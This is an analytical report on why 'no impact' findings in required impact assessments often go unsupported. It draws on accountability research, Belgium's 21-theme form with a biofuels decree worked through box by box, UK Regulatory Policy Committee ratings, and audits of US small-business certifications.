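# Findings of "no impact" in required impact assessments: written reasons, outside review and frontier AI

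## What a negative finding is and why it often lacks support

An impact assessment is a study of a plan's likely effects, written before the plan goes ahead. Many laws require one. An agency that wants to build a road may have to work out what will happen to the wetland beside it, and legislators have begun to put similar duties on companies that develop AI systems. Governments also assess their own draft rules, a practice called regulatory impact assessment. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that issues guidance on rulemaking, describes it as a way to compare the expected costs and benefits of a regulation with those of the alternatives, so that policymakers can choose the option with the greatest net benefit to society.

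A negative finding is an assessor's formal conclusion that a plan has no effect, or one too small to matter under the rule. Under many of these laws, an assessor who makes a negative finding no longer has to carry out most of the remaining duties. A US agency makes one when it certifies that a regulation will not significantly affect small businesses, and an AI developer makes one when it concludes that a new model is below a danger threshold.

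Allowing early exits makes sense because nobody can study everything in depth. Screening is a short first step to decide whether a full assessment is needed. In Denmark, according to Sustainable Governance Indicators' *Analytical Competence*, a comparison of how governments prepare policy, officials start to consider consequences when they first review a proposal, continue as its content and scope take shape, and write the detailed assessment in a final stage. The OECD treats screening, or threshold tests, as a first rule for deciding how deep the analysis must go. It argues that threshold tests that work let oversight bodies spend their time on the proposals that deserve it, and involve them early enough to avoid delays later. Countries have still been slow to adopt these tests, and in 2019 the OECD found that European Union member states were not using them to sort their regulatory proposals.

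In practice, screening often means filling in a template. A form might list a dozen headings, such as small firms, air quality and disabled people, with "yes" and "no" boxes beside each. An official who ticks "no" can usually move on to the next heading. An official who ticks "yes" has to say who will feel the effect, how large it is, what the alternatives are and what could soften it, and may then have to consult the people affected and send the result to a reviewer. An official with a deadline and no strong view either way therefore has a reason to tick "no".

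### Unjustified findings and wrong ones

A negative finding is unjustified if its stated evidence does not support it, and wrong if there is a significant effect. Findings often have one of these faults without the other. If an official ticks "no" without looking, for a rule that changes the typeface on a tax form, the finding is unjustified but almost certainly true. A biologist who carefully surveys a site in a month when the birds are elsewhere may produce a well-documented finding that is wrong.

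Anyone with the file can check whether a finding of no impact is supported. Errors in the finding itself usually show only when someone measures the effects after the plan has gone ahead, as the OECD recommends in its principles for regulatory impact assessment. The number of unsupported findings therefore doesn't measure how much harm occurred, and a finding with good support in the file can still be wrong.

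The share of negative findings that are correct can be a misleading measure of quality. Suppose an office screens 100 proposals, 10 of which have a real effect. It catches 4 of the 10 and raises no false alarms, so it issues 96 negative findings, of which 90 are right and 6 are wrong. About 94% of its negative findings are correct, even though it missed 60% of the proposals that have a real effect.

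An assessor who answered "no" on all 100 proposals would miss every real effect, yet the share of wrong negative findings would rise only from about 6% to 10%. When real effects are rare, almost any way of reaching a "no" will look accurate by this measure. The share of real effects missed is a more useful measure, but to calculate it someone has to find out which 10 proposals had them.

### What a "no" costs the assessor

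The pull towards the rubber stamp is easy to put in symbols. Let c be the cost to the assessor of a bare "no", and C the cost of a full analysis together with the duties that follow a "yes". Someone challenges the "no" with probability p, and a challenge costs the assessor L in rework, delay or embarrassment. The expected cost of the "no" is then c + pL, and it is the cheaper answer whenever

c + pL < C

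or, after rearranging, whenever p is below (C − c)/L.

In an invented example, a bare "no" takes 1 hour, a full analysis takes 200 hours, and a successful challenge adds the equivalent of 1,000 hours. The bare "no" then takes less expected time as long as the chance of a successful challenge stays below about 20%. A duty to give written reasons, meaning a recorded explanation of how the assessor reached the finding, raises the time a "no" takes (c). If the reasons take 20 hours, the cut-off falls only to about 18%. Outside review, meaning a check by a body that did not make the finding, raises the chance of a successful challenge (p). If that chance rises from 5% to 30%, the expected time for a bare "no" rises from 51 hours to 301, which is more than the full analysis takes.

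Heavier duties after a "yes" have the opposite effect, because they raise C. Suppose a legislature, hoping for stronger protection, doubles the work required after a "yes" from 200 hours to 400. The 301-hour "no" is then less work than a "yes" again, and the new duties have cancelled the effect of the review.

The size of L matters as much. In some systems, the worst an assessor faces after a challenge is an order to do the full analysis. L then equals C, at 200 hours, and answering "no" takes less time on average unless the chance of a challenge exceeds 99%.

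This inequality does not depend on whether the finding is true. If good and bad findings are equally likely to be challenged, pL discourages all negative findings alike, and a high enough pL would push the office in the earlier example into 90 needless analyses, or 18,000 hours of work. Review improves the findings only if weak ones are more likely to be challenged than strong ones. Written reasons probably help most by creating this difference. The extra hours they take are a small deterrent, but they give an outsider something to compare with the facts, which raises p for a poorly supported finding and lowers it for a well supported one. The reasons have to be specific to the case, since an assessor can paste in a stock paragraph in a minute. Outsiders also have to be able to read them, and the OECD found that only half of the EU's member states systematically published their assessments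 when consulting on primary laws.

The formula assumes an assessor who cares about nothing except their own costs, which is unfair to a lot of conscientious officials. It gives the direction of the pull and says little about how many people yield to it. Some unsupported findings have other causes anyway:

- The form may have a default. If "no" comes ticked in advance, or a blank counts as "no", a negative finding can exist without anyone having made a judgement.
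- The key word may have no definition. Two assessors who agree that a rule will cost small firms 2% of their profits can still disagree on whether that is "significant", and neither is demonstrably mistaken. The OECD notes a wide disparity in the definitions that countries use in their threshold tests.
- The assessment may come after the decision. Once a minister has announced a policy, a "yes" is an embarrassment and can no longer improve the plan much.
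- The assessor may lack data or training. Someone with no figures on an industry will find no evidence of harm to it, and it is a short step from there to writing that there is no harm.

### When having to explain a judgement improves it

Requirements for written reasons and outside review are based on the assumption that people judge better when they expect to answer for their judgements. Psychologists call this expectation accountability and have tested its effects since at least the early 1980s. By 1999 there were enough studies for Lerner and Tetlock, in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, to ask when accountability reduces bias, has no effect, or makes bias worse.

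Philip Tetlock later told the journalist Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. For accountability to help, he said, people must learn that they will have to explain themselves before they have made up their minds. They must also respect the audience, not know its views, and feel no pressure to defend something they have already said or done. If they think the audience has no legitimate claim to an explanation, they may harden their position or stop trying.

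An experiment with 325 people shows how much the timing matters. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked participants for their views on four controversies, including capital punishment and affirmative action. Some participants were promised confidentiality. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant, whose politics were liberal, conservative or unknown to them. Some wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and others did so afterwards. Trained scorers then rated the thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity, which is roughly how many sides of an issue a person saw and how far they connected them.

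Among those who wrote first, people facing an unknown audience averaged 2.05, against 1.56 for people who answered to nobody. Accountability had the reverse effect among those who had already committed themselves. People facing an unknown audience then averaged 1.39, against 1.64 for those who answered to nobody. People's thinking became simpler only when they had committed themselves and also expected to have to defend that commitment.

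An official who has to write reasons for a policy that the minister has already announced is much like that last group. The parallel is limited, because the experiment measured how complex people's thoughts were, not whether they were correct, and the differences were modest on a seven-point scale. People who knew whom they would be talking to, and had not yet taken a position, moved towards that person's politics. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising managers, describes something similar inside a firm, where managers who had to justify their answers could lean towards the style of reasoning that their own department found acceptable. An assessor who knows that the boss wants a "no" is also writing for an audience with known views.

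There is less evidence from professionals who do this sort of work. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, published in 2022, presented participants with 18 pieces of evidence about a bankrupt semi-public organisation, half of which pointed to mismanagement by its chief executive and half away from it. In the first two groups, 86 students and 77 regulatory professionals, telling people that someone would assess their judgement made no difference, apparently because some of them missed or disregarded that line in the instructions. For a third group, 85 judges and other legal professionals, the researchers replaced the line with the prospect of explaining themselves face to face to peers and professors. People who expected this recalled more of the evidence correctly and made fewer mistakes, but they were no more likely to weigh the pieces of evidence against each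 other instead of listing them. This is one modest sample and an artificial case, but it suggests that a sentence at the top of a form warning that somebody may check the answers will not achieve much by itself.

In the same experiments, almost half of the regulatory professionals recalled the case without a mistake, compared with 8% of the students. The professionals may simply have found the task more familiar, but even so, the result gives agencies a reason to assign impact forms to experienced staff rather than to whoever is free.

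What people are held accountable for also matters. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a ten-month tournament in which people forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. The researchers judged some forecasters only on accuracy, some on the quality of their method and explanations, and some on both. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which sums the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened, and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). The averaged forecasts of people judged only on accuracy scored 0.28, compared with 0.30 for those judged on both and 0.33 for those judged on method and explanations. A group with no accountability scored 0.41, but the researchers had recruited it separately and it was a poor match for the others.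 Forecasters judged on method and explanations did, however, write explanations that were more useful to other forecasters.

It is less clear whether answering for results works better in general. Three studies in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found that answering for one's reasoning improved judgement in simple tasks, but not in more complex ones. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) pooled nine experiments, including Chang and colleagues' tournament, and found no overall difference between the two approaches. When the reviewers split the experiments by task difficulty, answering for reasoning worked better in simple tasks and answering for results worked better in complex ones. This split is best treated as tentative, because results within each group still varied enormously and the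 table of studies gives identical group sizes for two unrelated experiments, which looks like a mistake.

If the hint is right, it is a problem for impact assessment. Predicting the effects of a rule or a product is complex, but assessors are held accountable almost entirely for their reasoning, because few people ever go back to measure the result. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) warn that checks on reasoning can become a ritual that keeps critics away, while analysts spend their effort on looking rigorous. Scoring people on results also has a weakness, because managers can raise their accuracy by taking on more easy predictions, such as the 90 harmless proposals in the invented example.

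One argument for written reasons doesn't depend on any of these experiments. Staszewski (2009), in *Reason-Giving and Accountability*, argues that a policy choice is democratically legitimate to the extent that officials support it with explanations that citizens of very different outlooks could reasonably accept. On that view, officials owe people an explanation even if writing it changes nobody's mind, so an unexplained finding of "no impact" is inadequate even when it is correct.

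### Kinds of outside review

Reviewers differ a great deal in what they can do to a finding they dislike, and so in how they change the assessor's sum.

| Kind of review | What the reviewer can do | Effect on p and L |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Comment on the finding; the assessor may ignore the comment | p can be high, but L is close to zero |
| Public rating | Publish a grade or an opinion on the quality of the assessment | L is mostly embarrassment, and depends on who reads the rating |
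| Concurrence | Withhold the written agreement without which the finding does not take effect | Every finding faces the check; L is delay or a full analysis |
| Court annulment | Cancel the finding, and sometimes the decision that rests on it | p is low unless somebody can afford to sue; L can be very large |
| Audit | Inspect findings, often a sample of them, against a standard | p depends on the size of the sample; L depends on who acts on the audit |

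Research on accountability suggests that the timing of a review matters as well as the reviewer's power. Advisers and concurring agencies usually see a finding while the assessor can still change it. Judges usually see it later, when the official who signed it has strong reasons to defend it. The prospect of a lawsuit may still improve the work beforehand, particularly because the official cannot know which judge will hear the case. Officials can more easily anticipate and write for the preferences of a concurring agency's staff if they deal with that agency every week.

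A reviewer also needs information. The legal scholars Stephenson and Gersen (2014), in *Over-Accountability*, observe that academics, reformers and courts work hard to remedy too little accountability, but that accountability can also do harm. That can happen here when a reviewer knows only what the assessor chose to write down. Such a reviewer can spot a "no" that has no support, but would pass the biologist's careful survey from the wrong month, and might send back a true finding because its author wrote it up badly.

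## Government impact forms in Belgium and the United Kingdom

Since 1 January 2014, Belgium's federal ministers have had to attach an impact assessment to most of the bills and decrees they bring to cabinet. A committee of officials comments on the assessment if a minister asks, and the minister can ignore the comments. In the United Kingdom, an independent committee rates the assessments of the most costly measures and publishes the result. In both countries, the department proposing the measure writes the assessment. Comparing the two systems gives only weak evidence of whether a public rating does more than optional advice, because they differ in many other ways, but each helps to explain failures in the other.

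### A single form for 21 themes

Belgium began with separate tests. Their dates appear in *Regelgevingsimpactanalyse (RIA)* (2024), a set of slides by the Impactanalysecomité, the committee that comments on the assessments. The "Kafka test" for administrative burdens came in 2004, followed by a sustainable development assessment and a gender test in 2007, a test for small firms in 2008, and a test of the effects on developing countries in March 2013.

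Parliament merged the five tests in a law of 15 December 2013, FOD Kanselarij van de Eerste Minister's *Wet houdende diverse bepalingen inzake administratieve vereenvoudiging* (2013). Under this law, ministers must assess the likely effects of any draft before the cabinet approves it. Treaties, purely formal measures and rules about the government's own organisation are exempt. Ministers can also skip the assessment for reasons of national security, public order or urgency.

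The form covers 21 themes, from poverty to policy towards developing countries. For 17 of them, an official chooses between "positive impact", "negative impact" and "no impact". The other four (gender equality, small firms, administrative burdens and developing countries) have more detailed questions. BOSA, the federal department that coordinates the assessments, says in its manual for the form, *Manuel pour la réalisation de l'analyse d'impact* (2014), that this is because three of them have their own legal basis and small firms are the subject of a European recommendation.

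For most themes, officials who choose "positive" or "negative" have to explain the impact and describe anything they have done to reduce a negative one. The manual contains no such instruction for "no impact". This is understandable because, according to the manual, most drafts affect only a few themes, and officials shouldn't need to explain why a change to pension paperwork doesn't affect biodiversity. But it also means that readers can't tell from the form whether officials considered a theme carefully before choosing "no impact".

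Under the manual, a minister who skips the assessment because a measure is urgent has to justify the urgency in the opening text of the law or decree, so skipping the form requires more explanation than completing it and ticking "no impact" 17 times. The manual also advises officials to give an impact more weight, and analyse it more closely, when its consequences are uncertain. That is good advice, but an official who is unsure whether there is any impact can tick "no impact" without recording the doubt.

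### The biofuels decree, box by box

FPS Economy's *Royal decree laying down detailed rules on biofuels from co-processed biomass* (2024), a draft decree from the energy minister and the federal economy department, has a completed impact form dated 29 November 2024. In co-processing, a refinery runs plant matter or other biomass through the same equipment as fossil fuel, so someone must calculate how much of the finished product counts as biofuel. The decree sets the rules for approving the process and the biofuel percentage, and requires producers to report their quantities for an official energy register.

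The decree also changes the market in energy units, which fuel companies can use to meet their renewable energy targets. It limits transfers of these units between companies and stops intermediaries from selling them, apparently because such trading raises the price for the companies that need them.

| Part of the form | What the department wrote |
|---|---|
| Sources used for the assessment | "Not applicable" |
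| 1–2: poverty; equal opportunities | Nothing |
| 3: gender equality | "Not applicable", in the space for explaining why |
| 4–8: health; employment; consumption and production; economic development; investments | Nothing |
| 9: research and development | One sentence, on encouraging a new way of producing fuel |
| 10: small firms | Refineries are the firms concerned; their biofuel counts towards the targets if they submit a technical file and report their production |
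| 11: administrative burden | Nothing |
| 12: energy | Two paragraphs on compliance with EU law and progress towards renewable energy targets |
| 13–14: mobility; food | Nothing |
| 15: climate change | The same two paragraphs as for energy |
| 16–20: natural resources; air; biodiversity; nuisance; government | Nothing |
| 21: developing countries | "Not applicable", in the space for explaining why |

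Of the 17 themes where officials choose between positive, negative and no impact, only research, energy and climate change have an explanation. Officials must explain positive and negative impacts, so the other 14 answers are presumably "no impact", given without reasons. If any of the 14 was positive or negative, the department omitted a required explanation.

For gender equality and developing countries, the form does have a space for explaining the answer. No follow-up questions come after it, which suggests that it is meant for people who have just answered that there is no impact. The department wrote "Not applicable" in both spaces. Adding a box for written reasons will therefore not produce any unless somebody sends back forms with answers like that.

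Many of the unexplained answers may well be true. Rules for measuring the biofuel in diesel probably have little effect on poverty or noise. The answers on food and natural resources are less obviously true, because some biofuels come from crops that compete with food for land. The decree may not affect how much of those crops farmers grow, since it mostly deals with how to count the fuel. One sentence saying so would have been enough to explain the answers.

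The lack of detail about administrative burden is harder to defend. In the box on small firms, the department describes a duty to submit a technical file and report production. According to a note in that box, officials are supposed to detail administrative burdens in the next one, but the department gave no details there. Even a reader who knows nothing about refineries can see the problem. The department either answered in the second box that companies face no burden, which contradicts the first, or answered that they do and failed to describe it.

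The department also left gaps in its answer on small firms. The form has a space for the number of companies and the percentage that are small, but the department named only the sector. It didn't mention the intermediaries whose sales of energy units the decree would stop, although it had described that change in its summary two pages earlier. These traders are the people most likely to lose business, though they may be few, or the policy may be right to exclude them.

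This single form cannot show what is typical, but it fits the general description by Norman Vander Putten, a legal scholar at UCLouvain Saint-Louis in Brussels. In *Le mainstreaming chiffré comme outil de transformation sociétale*, he reports that Belgian assessments are regularly only one sentence long. To him, the 2013 law seems to require figures, but he finds that assessments rarely contain any.

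### Advice that a minister can decline

The Impact Assessment Committee could catch most of these faults, because its job includes checking whether answers are complete, accurate and relevant. It has five working days to do so. But a minister's office decides whether to send it the form, and its recommendations are not binding. In its slides, the committee calls this "self-evaluation" and lists the lack of any required validation as one of the approach's disadvantages.

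The committee appears to have the relevant expertise. The slides name officials from five federal bodies, whose subjects match the five tests that parliament merged: administrative simplification, sustainable development, equality between women and men, small firms and development cooperation. A gender specialist would presumably have questioned the answer "Not applicable". But the assessors with the most to hide have the least reason to ask for the committee's opinion. In the incentive formula, a challenge is unlikely and has almost no consequences for the assessor.

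Vander Putten sees a deeper conflict of interest, because the minister's political staff assess drafts they wrote themselves. He contrasts this with a Belgian law on election promises, under which the Federal Planning Bureau, a public forecasting body, calculates the effects of each party's main proposals.

Employers and unions have made similar complaints. They sit together on the Central Economic Council (CRB), which unanimously adopted *Naar regelgeving die beleidsdoelstellingen realiseert tegen minimale kosten* (2020). The council concluded from the Impact Assessment Committee's annual reports that officials had not always completed the assessments, and that those they did complete were substandard. It described many as wrong or not objective. It wanted career civil servants to take a larger part, since good analysis takes time that ministers' offices lack. It also wanted an agenda of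 planned rules published early, so that assessments could start before the decision. Finally, it asked for stronger independent oversight, perhaps by the committee, the Council of State or the finance inspectorate.

None of these critics gives the share of "no impact" answers that lack reasons. The committee is the obvious body to count them, but it seems to report less regularly than the system's designers intended. The manual provides for a report every year, and the OECD says the committee reports annually. But in December 2024, nearly 11 years after the law took effect, the committee referred readers to its "three reports".

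Belgian courts have done little to enforce the assessment requirement. The Constitutional Court has no power to examine how the government prepared a law. The Council of State can annul decrees, but Vander Putten knew of no case in which it had done so because of a missing or poor assessment. Yet the Council's own section that advises on draft laws seems to regard the assessment as a formality whose omission can make a measure void, and it regularly points out omissions. Some interim rulings between 2017 and 2019, in cases about a missing gender test, have made annulment on such grounds slightly more likely. Vander Putten argues that the Council should annul a decree if there is no assessment, and perhaps also if the assessment is so frivolous that nobody can really have examined the effects.

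The timing of assessments makes these problems worse. In its 2025 account of Belgium, the OECD reports that assessments often come late and rarely support decisions, and that the government introduces a significant number of laws without any. Belgian governments are coalitions, and Vander Putten observes that the parties have usually settled most of their bargains by the time anyone fills in the form. Officials then write to defend a deal, and accountability seems to help least in that situation.

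Parliament may also receive the assessment late. In the printed file for the Chambre des représentants' *Projet de loi-programme* (2026), a bill covering several policy areas, the bill is document number one and the impact assessment, dated 2 March 2026, is number six. Three sets of amendments come between them. The cabinet may have seen the assessment much sooner, but members of parliament who relied on the printed file were already amending the bill when the assessment appeared. The OECD found in 2021 that the government no longer published assessments of subordinate rules, such as decrees, so outsiders have sometimes had no assessment to read.

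The OECD also criticises the lack of any rule for matching effort to importance. Every draft that needs an assessment gets the same form, so an official working on a minor decree answers as many questions as one working on a major reform. This probably explains some of the blank answers on the biofuels form, since officials who have to answer 21 questions for every assessment learn to answer most of them quickly.

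In May 2024 the federal government acknowledged many of these problems and approved an action plan, according to news.belgium.be's *Analyse d'impact de la réglementation* (2024). The government noted that the Court of Audit, government departments and business groups largely agreed on what was wrong. Ministers must now get each assessment, submitted with a summary sheet, approved by the working groups that coordinate policy. The government also rearranged the themes around the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals and decided that officials would use only an online form from 1 January 2025.

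Approval by a working group may be a bigger change than the new themes. Staff from other ministers' offices would see the assessment early and could reject it. But they would also be judging a colleague's policy, and a coalition partner who wants the policy has little reason to challenge its biodiversity answer. The government's announcement contains no new duty to explain a "no impact" answer. An online form could easily enforce such a duty by rejecting an empty box, although the biofuels department has already shown a way around that check.

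The Belgian region of Flanders was once a pioneer of impact assessment, but it ran into the same quality problems and dropped its general requirement. Its ministers now include an impact analysis in the explanatory text of a draft "where relevant", so the drafter decides whether one is relevant. Wallonia, by contrast, passed a rule in 2019 requiring its government to examine the climate effect of every decision. According to Vander Putten, the government never specified how to do this, so no climate tests take place.

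### Published ratings in the United Kingdom

The British system relies on embarrassment to influence departments. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which the UK government set up in 2009, consists of economists, lawyers, business people and others from outside the civil service. They judge the evidence and analysis in a department's assessment but take no position on the policy. They give the assessment a green rating if they consider it fit for purpose and a red rating if they do not. Before issuing a red rating, the committee normally warns the department, which can then repair the assessment and resubmit it. Officials therefore have a reason to listen while they can still make changes. Belgian ministers can avoid ever receiving such a warning.

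A red rating does not stop a bill. In November 2022 the committee gave one to the assessment of the Retained EU Law Bill, which covered laws Britain had kept after leaving the European Union. MPs had held their main debate on the bill's principles a month earlier. In February 2023 the committee gave another to the assessment of a bill on minimum service levels during strikes, three weeks after the House of Commons had passed the bill.

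The Employment Rights Bill followed much the same course. The government published its impact assessment on 21 October 2024, the day of the main debate, and the committee published its opinion on 25 November. The committee rated the package red and found that eight of its 23 assessments were not fit for purpose. Parliament eventually passed all three bills.

The ratings let opponents of each bill quote an independent body instead of relying on their own suspicions, and showed the department and its critics which eight assessments were weak. But they came too late to inform the first votes, and a minister determined to pass a bill can tolerate bad publicity. The timing problem is similar to Belgium's, even though the reviewers' powers differ.

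The committee also sees only some of the assessments that departments produce. With some exceptions, a department can avoid its scrutiny by estimating that a measure's net direct cost to business is below a threshold, which the government doubled in 2023 from £5 million to £10 million a year. The usual argument for screening applies here, since a threshold lets reviewers concentrate on larger measures. Belgium has no such filter, and its system shows the drawbacks of reviewing without one.

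A low cost estimate can exempt an assessment from outside review, even though the estimate is one of the things a reviewer ought to check. Suppose a new record-keeping rule applies to 50,000 firms, and an hour of staff time costs £40. If the department assumes that each firm will spend four hours a year on it, the total is £8 million and the committee does not see the assessment. If it assumes six hours, the total is £12 million and the committee does. Whether anyone outside the department looks at the figures therefore depends on a difference of two hours per firm, and there may be little evidence before the rule takes effect to show which assumption is right.

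In Belgium, an official who answers "no impact" does not have to explain why. In Britain, a claim that costs are below the threshold is also a negative finding, and it can spare the official review by an outsider who would have asked for an explanation. In the United States, agencies that make a comparable claim about small firms have had to publish a statement of the supporting facts since 1996.

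The threshold also complicates the most natural measure of the committee's success, the share of assessments that pass when a department first submits them. A rise in that share could mean that officials are doing better work in anticipation of the review, or that the committee is seeing different assessments. Suppose 60 out of 100 assessments pass on first submission. The government then raises the threshold so that the 50 smallest measures, of which only 20 had passed, no longer need scrutiny. The committee now passes 40 of the remaining 50, so its pass rate rises from 60% to 80% even though the assessments are no better than before.

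The effect could be the opposite if small measures tend to have better assessments. Either way, comparing pass rates before and after a change in the threshold means little without also knowing how many assessments departments submitted and how large the measures were. Late and missing assessments distort the pass rate further, because the committee cannot fail an assessment it never receives.

British assessments may be better because an independent committee rates them, but a comparison with Belgium cannot establish this. Nobody has scored the two countries' assessments on the same scale, and they cover different kinds of measures. The Belgian form covers 21 themes for almost every cabinet measure, while the British threshold selects measures that are costly to business, where departments have more reason to calculate the effects and lobbyists have more reason to check the calculations.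 Belgian coalitions also bargain over a policy before officials assess it, so a committee with stronger powers might still review the policy only after the parties had made a deal, even if that deal were different.

A comparison within Britain would be more informative. Researchers could take assessments with estimated costs of £8 million to £12 million a year and have the same experts grade them all without knowing which ones the committee had reviewed. If review improves assessments, those above the £10 million threshold should be noticeably better supported. The researchers would first have to count how many estimates fall just below £10 million. A cluster around £9 million would spoil the comparison, because departments would be choosing whether their assessments were reviewed, but it would also be fairly direct evidence that some of them pick their estimates to avoid the committee.

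## US certifications that a rule will not significantly affect small businesses

A 1996 law requires US agencies to publish supporting facts when they certify that a rule will not significantly affect small businesses. The record is difficult to use as evidence of what written reasons achieve, because Congress never defined the key terms and the same law made several other changes.

### Full analysis or certification

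Congress passed the Regulatory Flexibility Act in 1980 out of concern that a uniform rule weighs more heavily on a firm with few staff than on a large one. The Act covers "small entities", which include small businesses, small local governments and some small non-profit organisations. Agencies don't have to choose the rule that burdens these entities least, but they do have to go through a fixed procedure:

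1. The agency checks whether the Act applies. In general, it applies only to rules that the agency must first publish as a proposal for public comment.
2. With the proposal, the agency publishes an initial analysis of the effects on small entities and of any significant alternatives that would reduce them. Instead of doing this, the head of the agency may certify that the proposal will have no "significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities".
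3. The public comments on the proposal.
4. With the final rule, the agency publishes a final analysis, which answers the comments and describes what it did to reduce the burden, or it certifies the final rule.

An agency that certifies a rule does not have to do the analysis at either stage. It also does not have to write a compliance guide for small firms, because the guide is required only for rules that have a final analysis.

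Under the original Act, a certification needed "a succinct statement explaining the reasons". A 1996 law replaced this phrase with "a statement providing the factual basis" and allowed small entities to challenge a certification in court. It also required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration to convene a panel before proposing any rule that they did not certify. Each panel includes officials from the agency, the White House budget office and the Office of Advocacy, an independent office within the Small Business Administration (SBA) that represents small firms inside the government. The panel collects advice from representatives of small entities and has 60 days to report. Congress extended the panel requirement to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010.

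### What two reviewers found

Agencies certify most of their important rules. *Regulatory Flexibility Act*, an April 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor of federal agencies, covered rules from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that the government classed as significant, usually because of their economic or policy effects. Agencies certified 142 of the 195 that came under the Act, or 73%, at the proposal stage.

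The auditors then read all 55 certifications from four agencies: EPA, the SBA, the Department of Energy, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programmes. All 55 contained a statement of the factual basis. A few were hard to recognise as certifications. In one rule, the head of the SBA wrote only that the agency did not believe the impact would be significant, and GAO had to ask officials whether they had meant this as a certification.

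For 37 of the 55, the auditors also checked whether the analysis had the elements that the Office of Advocacy and other bodies recommend.

| Missing element | Certifications out of 37 |
|---|---|
| Any consideration of indirect effects | 30 |
| A threshold for a "substantial number" of small entities | 27 |
| A threshold for a "significant" impact | 13 |
| Any consideration of benefits to small entities | 11 |
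| A source for the cost figures | 9 |
| A source for the number of small entities | 7 |
| An estimate of the number of small entities | 6 |
| An estimate of the cost to small entities | 5 |

The missing thresholds are the most serious gap for anyone trying to check a certification. If an agency writes that 40 small firms will pay more and that 40 is not a substantial number, a reader can't dispute this without knowing what number the agency would consider substantial. Some gaps are more excusable, because the Act does not require agencies to consider indirect effects and some of the EPA rules without thresholds reduced the burden on business.

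This closer check left out the 18 certifications in which the agency had concluded that the rule affected no small entities or had no economic impact. Leaving them out makes sense if there is nothing to measure, but they are also the clearest negative findings in the sample. In one case, the Department of Energy proposed new definitions for common types of light bulb and certified the proposal without further analysis. In the final rule, the department found that eight small manufacturers could be affected. Its officials told GAO that the rule had no economic effects and that earlier rulemakings had covered small firms. Eight may well not be a substantial number, so the certification was not necessarily wrong, but the proposal gave small manufacturers little information to check it against.

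The Federal Aviation Administration handled its uncertainty better when it proposed extending safety management systems to more airports. It certified the proposal but asked for comments on what compliance would cost small entities. Many commenters described extra burdens on small airports. The agency withdrew the certification, did a final analysis and changed the rule to cover fewer small airports. Agencies reversed themselves in this way in only two of the 142 cases.

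*Unlawful Disregard for Small Business Regulatory Burdens* (Mulligan 2026) reached a much harsher conclusion. Casey Mulligan, who heads the Office of Advocacy under President Trump, examined the Biden administration's final rules. He considers a certification to have a basis only if it gives an estimate or range for both the number of small entities the rule will affect and the typical cost to each. He found that 60 of 204 certified major rules (29%) and 2,687 of 3,856 certified non-major rules (70%) lacked one or both. Major rules are mostly those expected to affect the economy by at least $100 million a year.

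The second figure is more striking but probably less important. Mulligan left out several high-volume types of aviation rule because they are routine, but the total still includes other routine rules, such as the Coast Guard's safety zones, which close an area of water, often briefly, for an event such as a fireworks display. An official who certifies one of these rules with a single stock sentence has not justified the finding, but it is very likely true. Calculating the average loss per fishing boat would take time and protect hardly anyone.

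Even some major rules have little to do with small firms. Mulligan leaves the Department of Veterans Affairs out of his ranking of agencies that certify the most major rules because its rules mainly concern benefits, clinics and staff. But his count of major rules certified without a basis includes three from the department.

Artificial intelligence classified the notices, so the counts also depend on how reliably software can find an estimate in a long legal document. Mulligan is an appointee judging the previous administration, and his report calls certifications "Orwellian". He gives no matching count for any other president, so his figures can't show that Biden's agencies were worse than their predecessors.

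The two reviews' factual findings are closer than their tone suggests. In GAO's sample of 37 certifications, six had no estimate of the number of small entities and five had no estimate of the cost. Depending on how many lacked both, between six and 11 (16% to 30%) would fail Mulligan's test. His own figure for major rules is 29%. The samples differ, so the match may be partly luck, but the reviewers disagree mostly about what the missing estimates mean in law.

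### What counts as a factual basis

GAO concluded that the certifications "generally met" the requirements of the Act. The Office of Advocacy objected before publication that some of them, particularly EPA's, lacked an adequate factual basis. GAO replied that the Act requires a statement of the factual basis but does not list its required contents or define an adequate one. The Office of Advocacy has published a detailed guide to certification, but agencies are not legally required to follow it.

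There are good reasons for this position. An auditor who treats good advice as law is inventing obligations, and agencies could fairly complain that nobody had told them about the test. Congress has also had plenty of chances to settle the matter, as GAO began asking it in 1991 to clarify the Act or let somebody else do so. *Regulatory Flexibility Act* (Rezendes, 2001), GAO's testimony to a Senate committee, still listed basic questions that Congress had left open, such as whether agencies should measure impact as a share of revenue and, if so, whether 1% or 3% is significant. In the 2025 audit, GAO did report the weaknesses it found and recommended that the agencies improve their procedures.

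The best opposing argument is in the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Statement of Actions Taken in Response to GAO Report Number GAO-25-106950* (2025), Mulligan's October letter to Congress and GAO. He argues that when Congress replaced "reasons" with "factual basis" in 1996, the change achieved nothing if any sentence of explanation is enough. A statement contradicted by the agency's own figures cannot be a factual basis, however clearly the agency presents it. He also argues that Congress would not have required compliance guides only for rules that need the full analysis if it had expected agencies to certify rules that matter to small firms.

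Mulligan's examples are most persuasive where an agency seems to contradict itself. In 2024 the Department of Agriculture revised the list of foods available under WIC, a nutrition programme for women, infants and young children. Mulligan reports that the department certified that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses, even though nearly 90% of the affected shops were small and it expected at least 1.67 million hours of paperwork and thought about 150 small shops might leave the programme. The certification could be right if 150 is a tiny share of the shops and the hours are thinly spread. But an agency with those numbers in the same document should explain why they don't amount to a significant impact, and someone checking only that a statement is present would not ask for that explanation.

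He is less persuasive when he treats a rule's overall importance as evidence that its certification is false. A rule can cost the economy a great deal and have little effect on small firms. He lists nine certified rules that Congress later overturned, including one on overdraft lending by "very large financial institutions".

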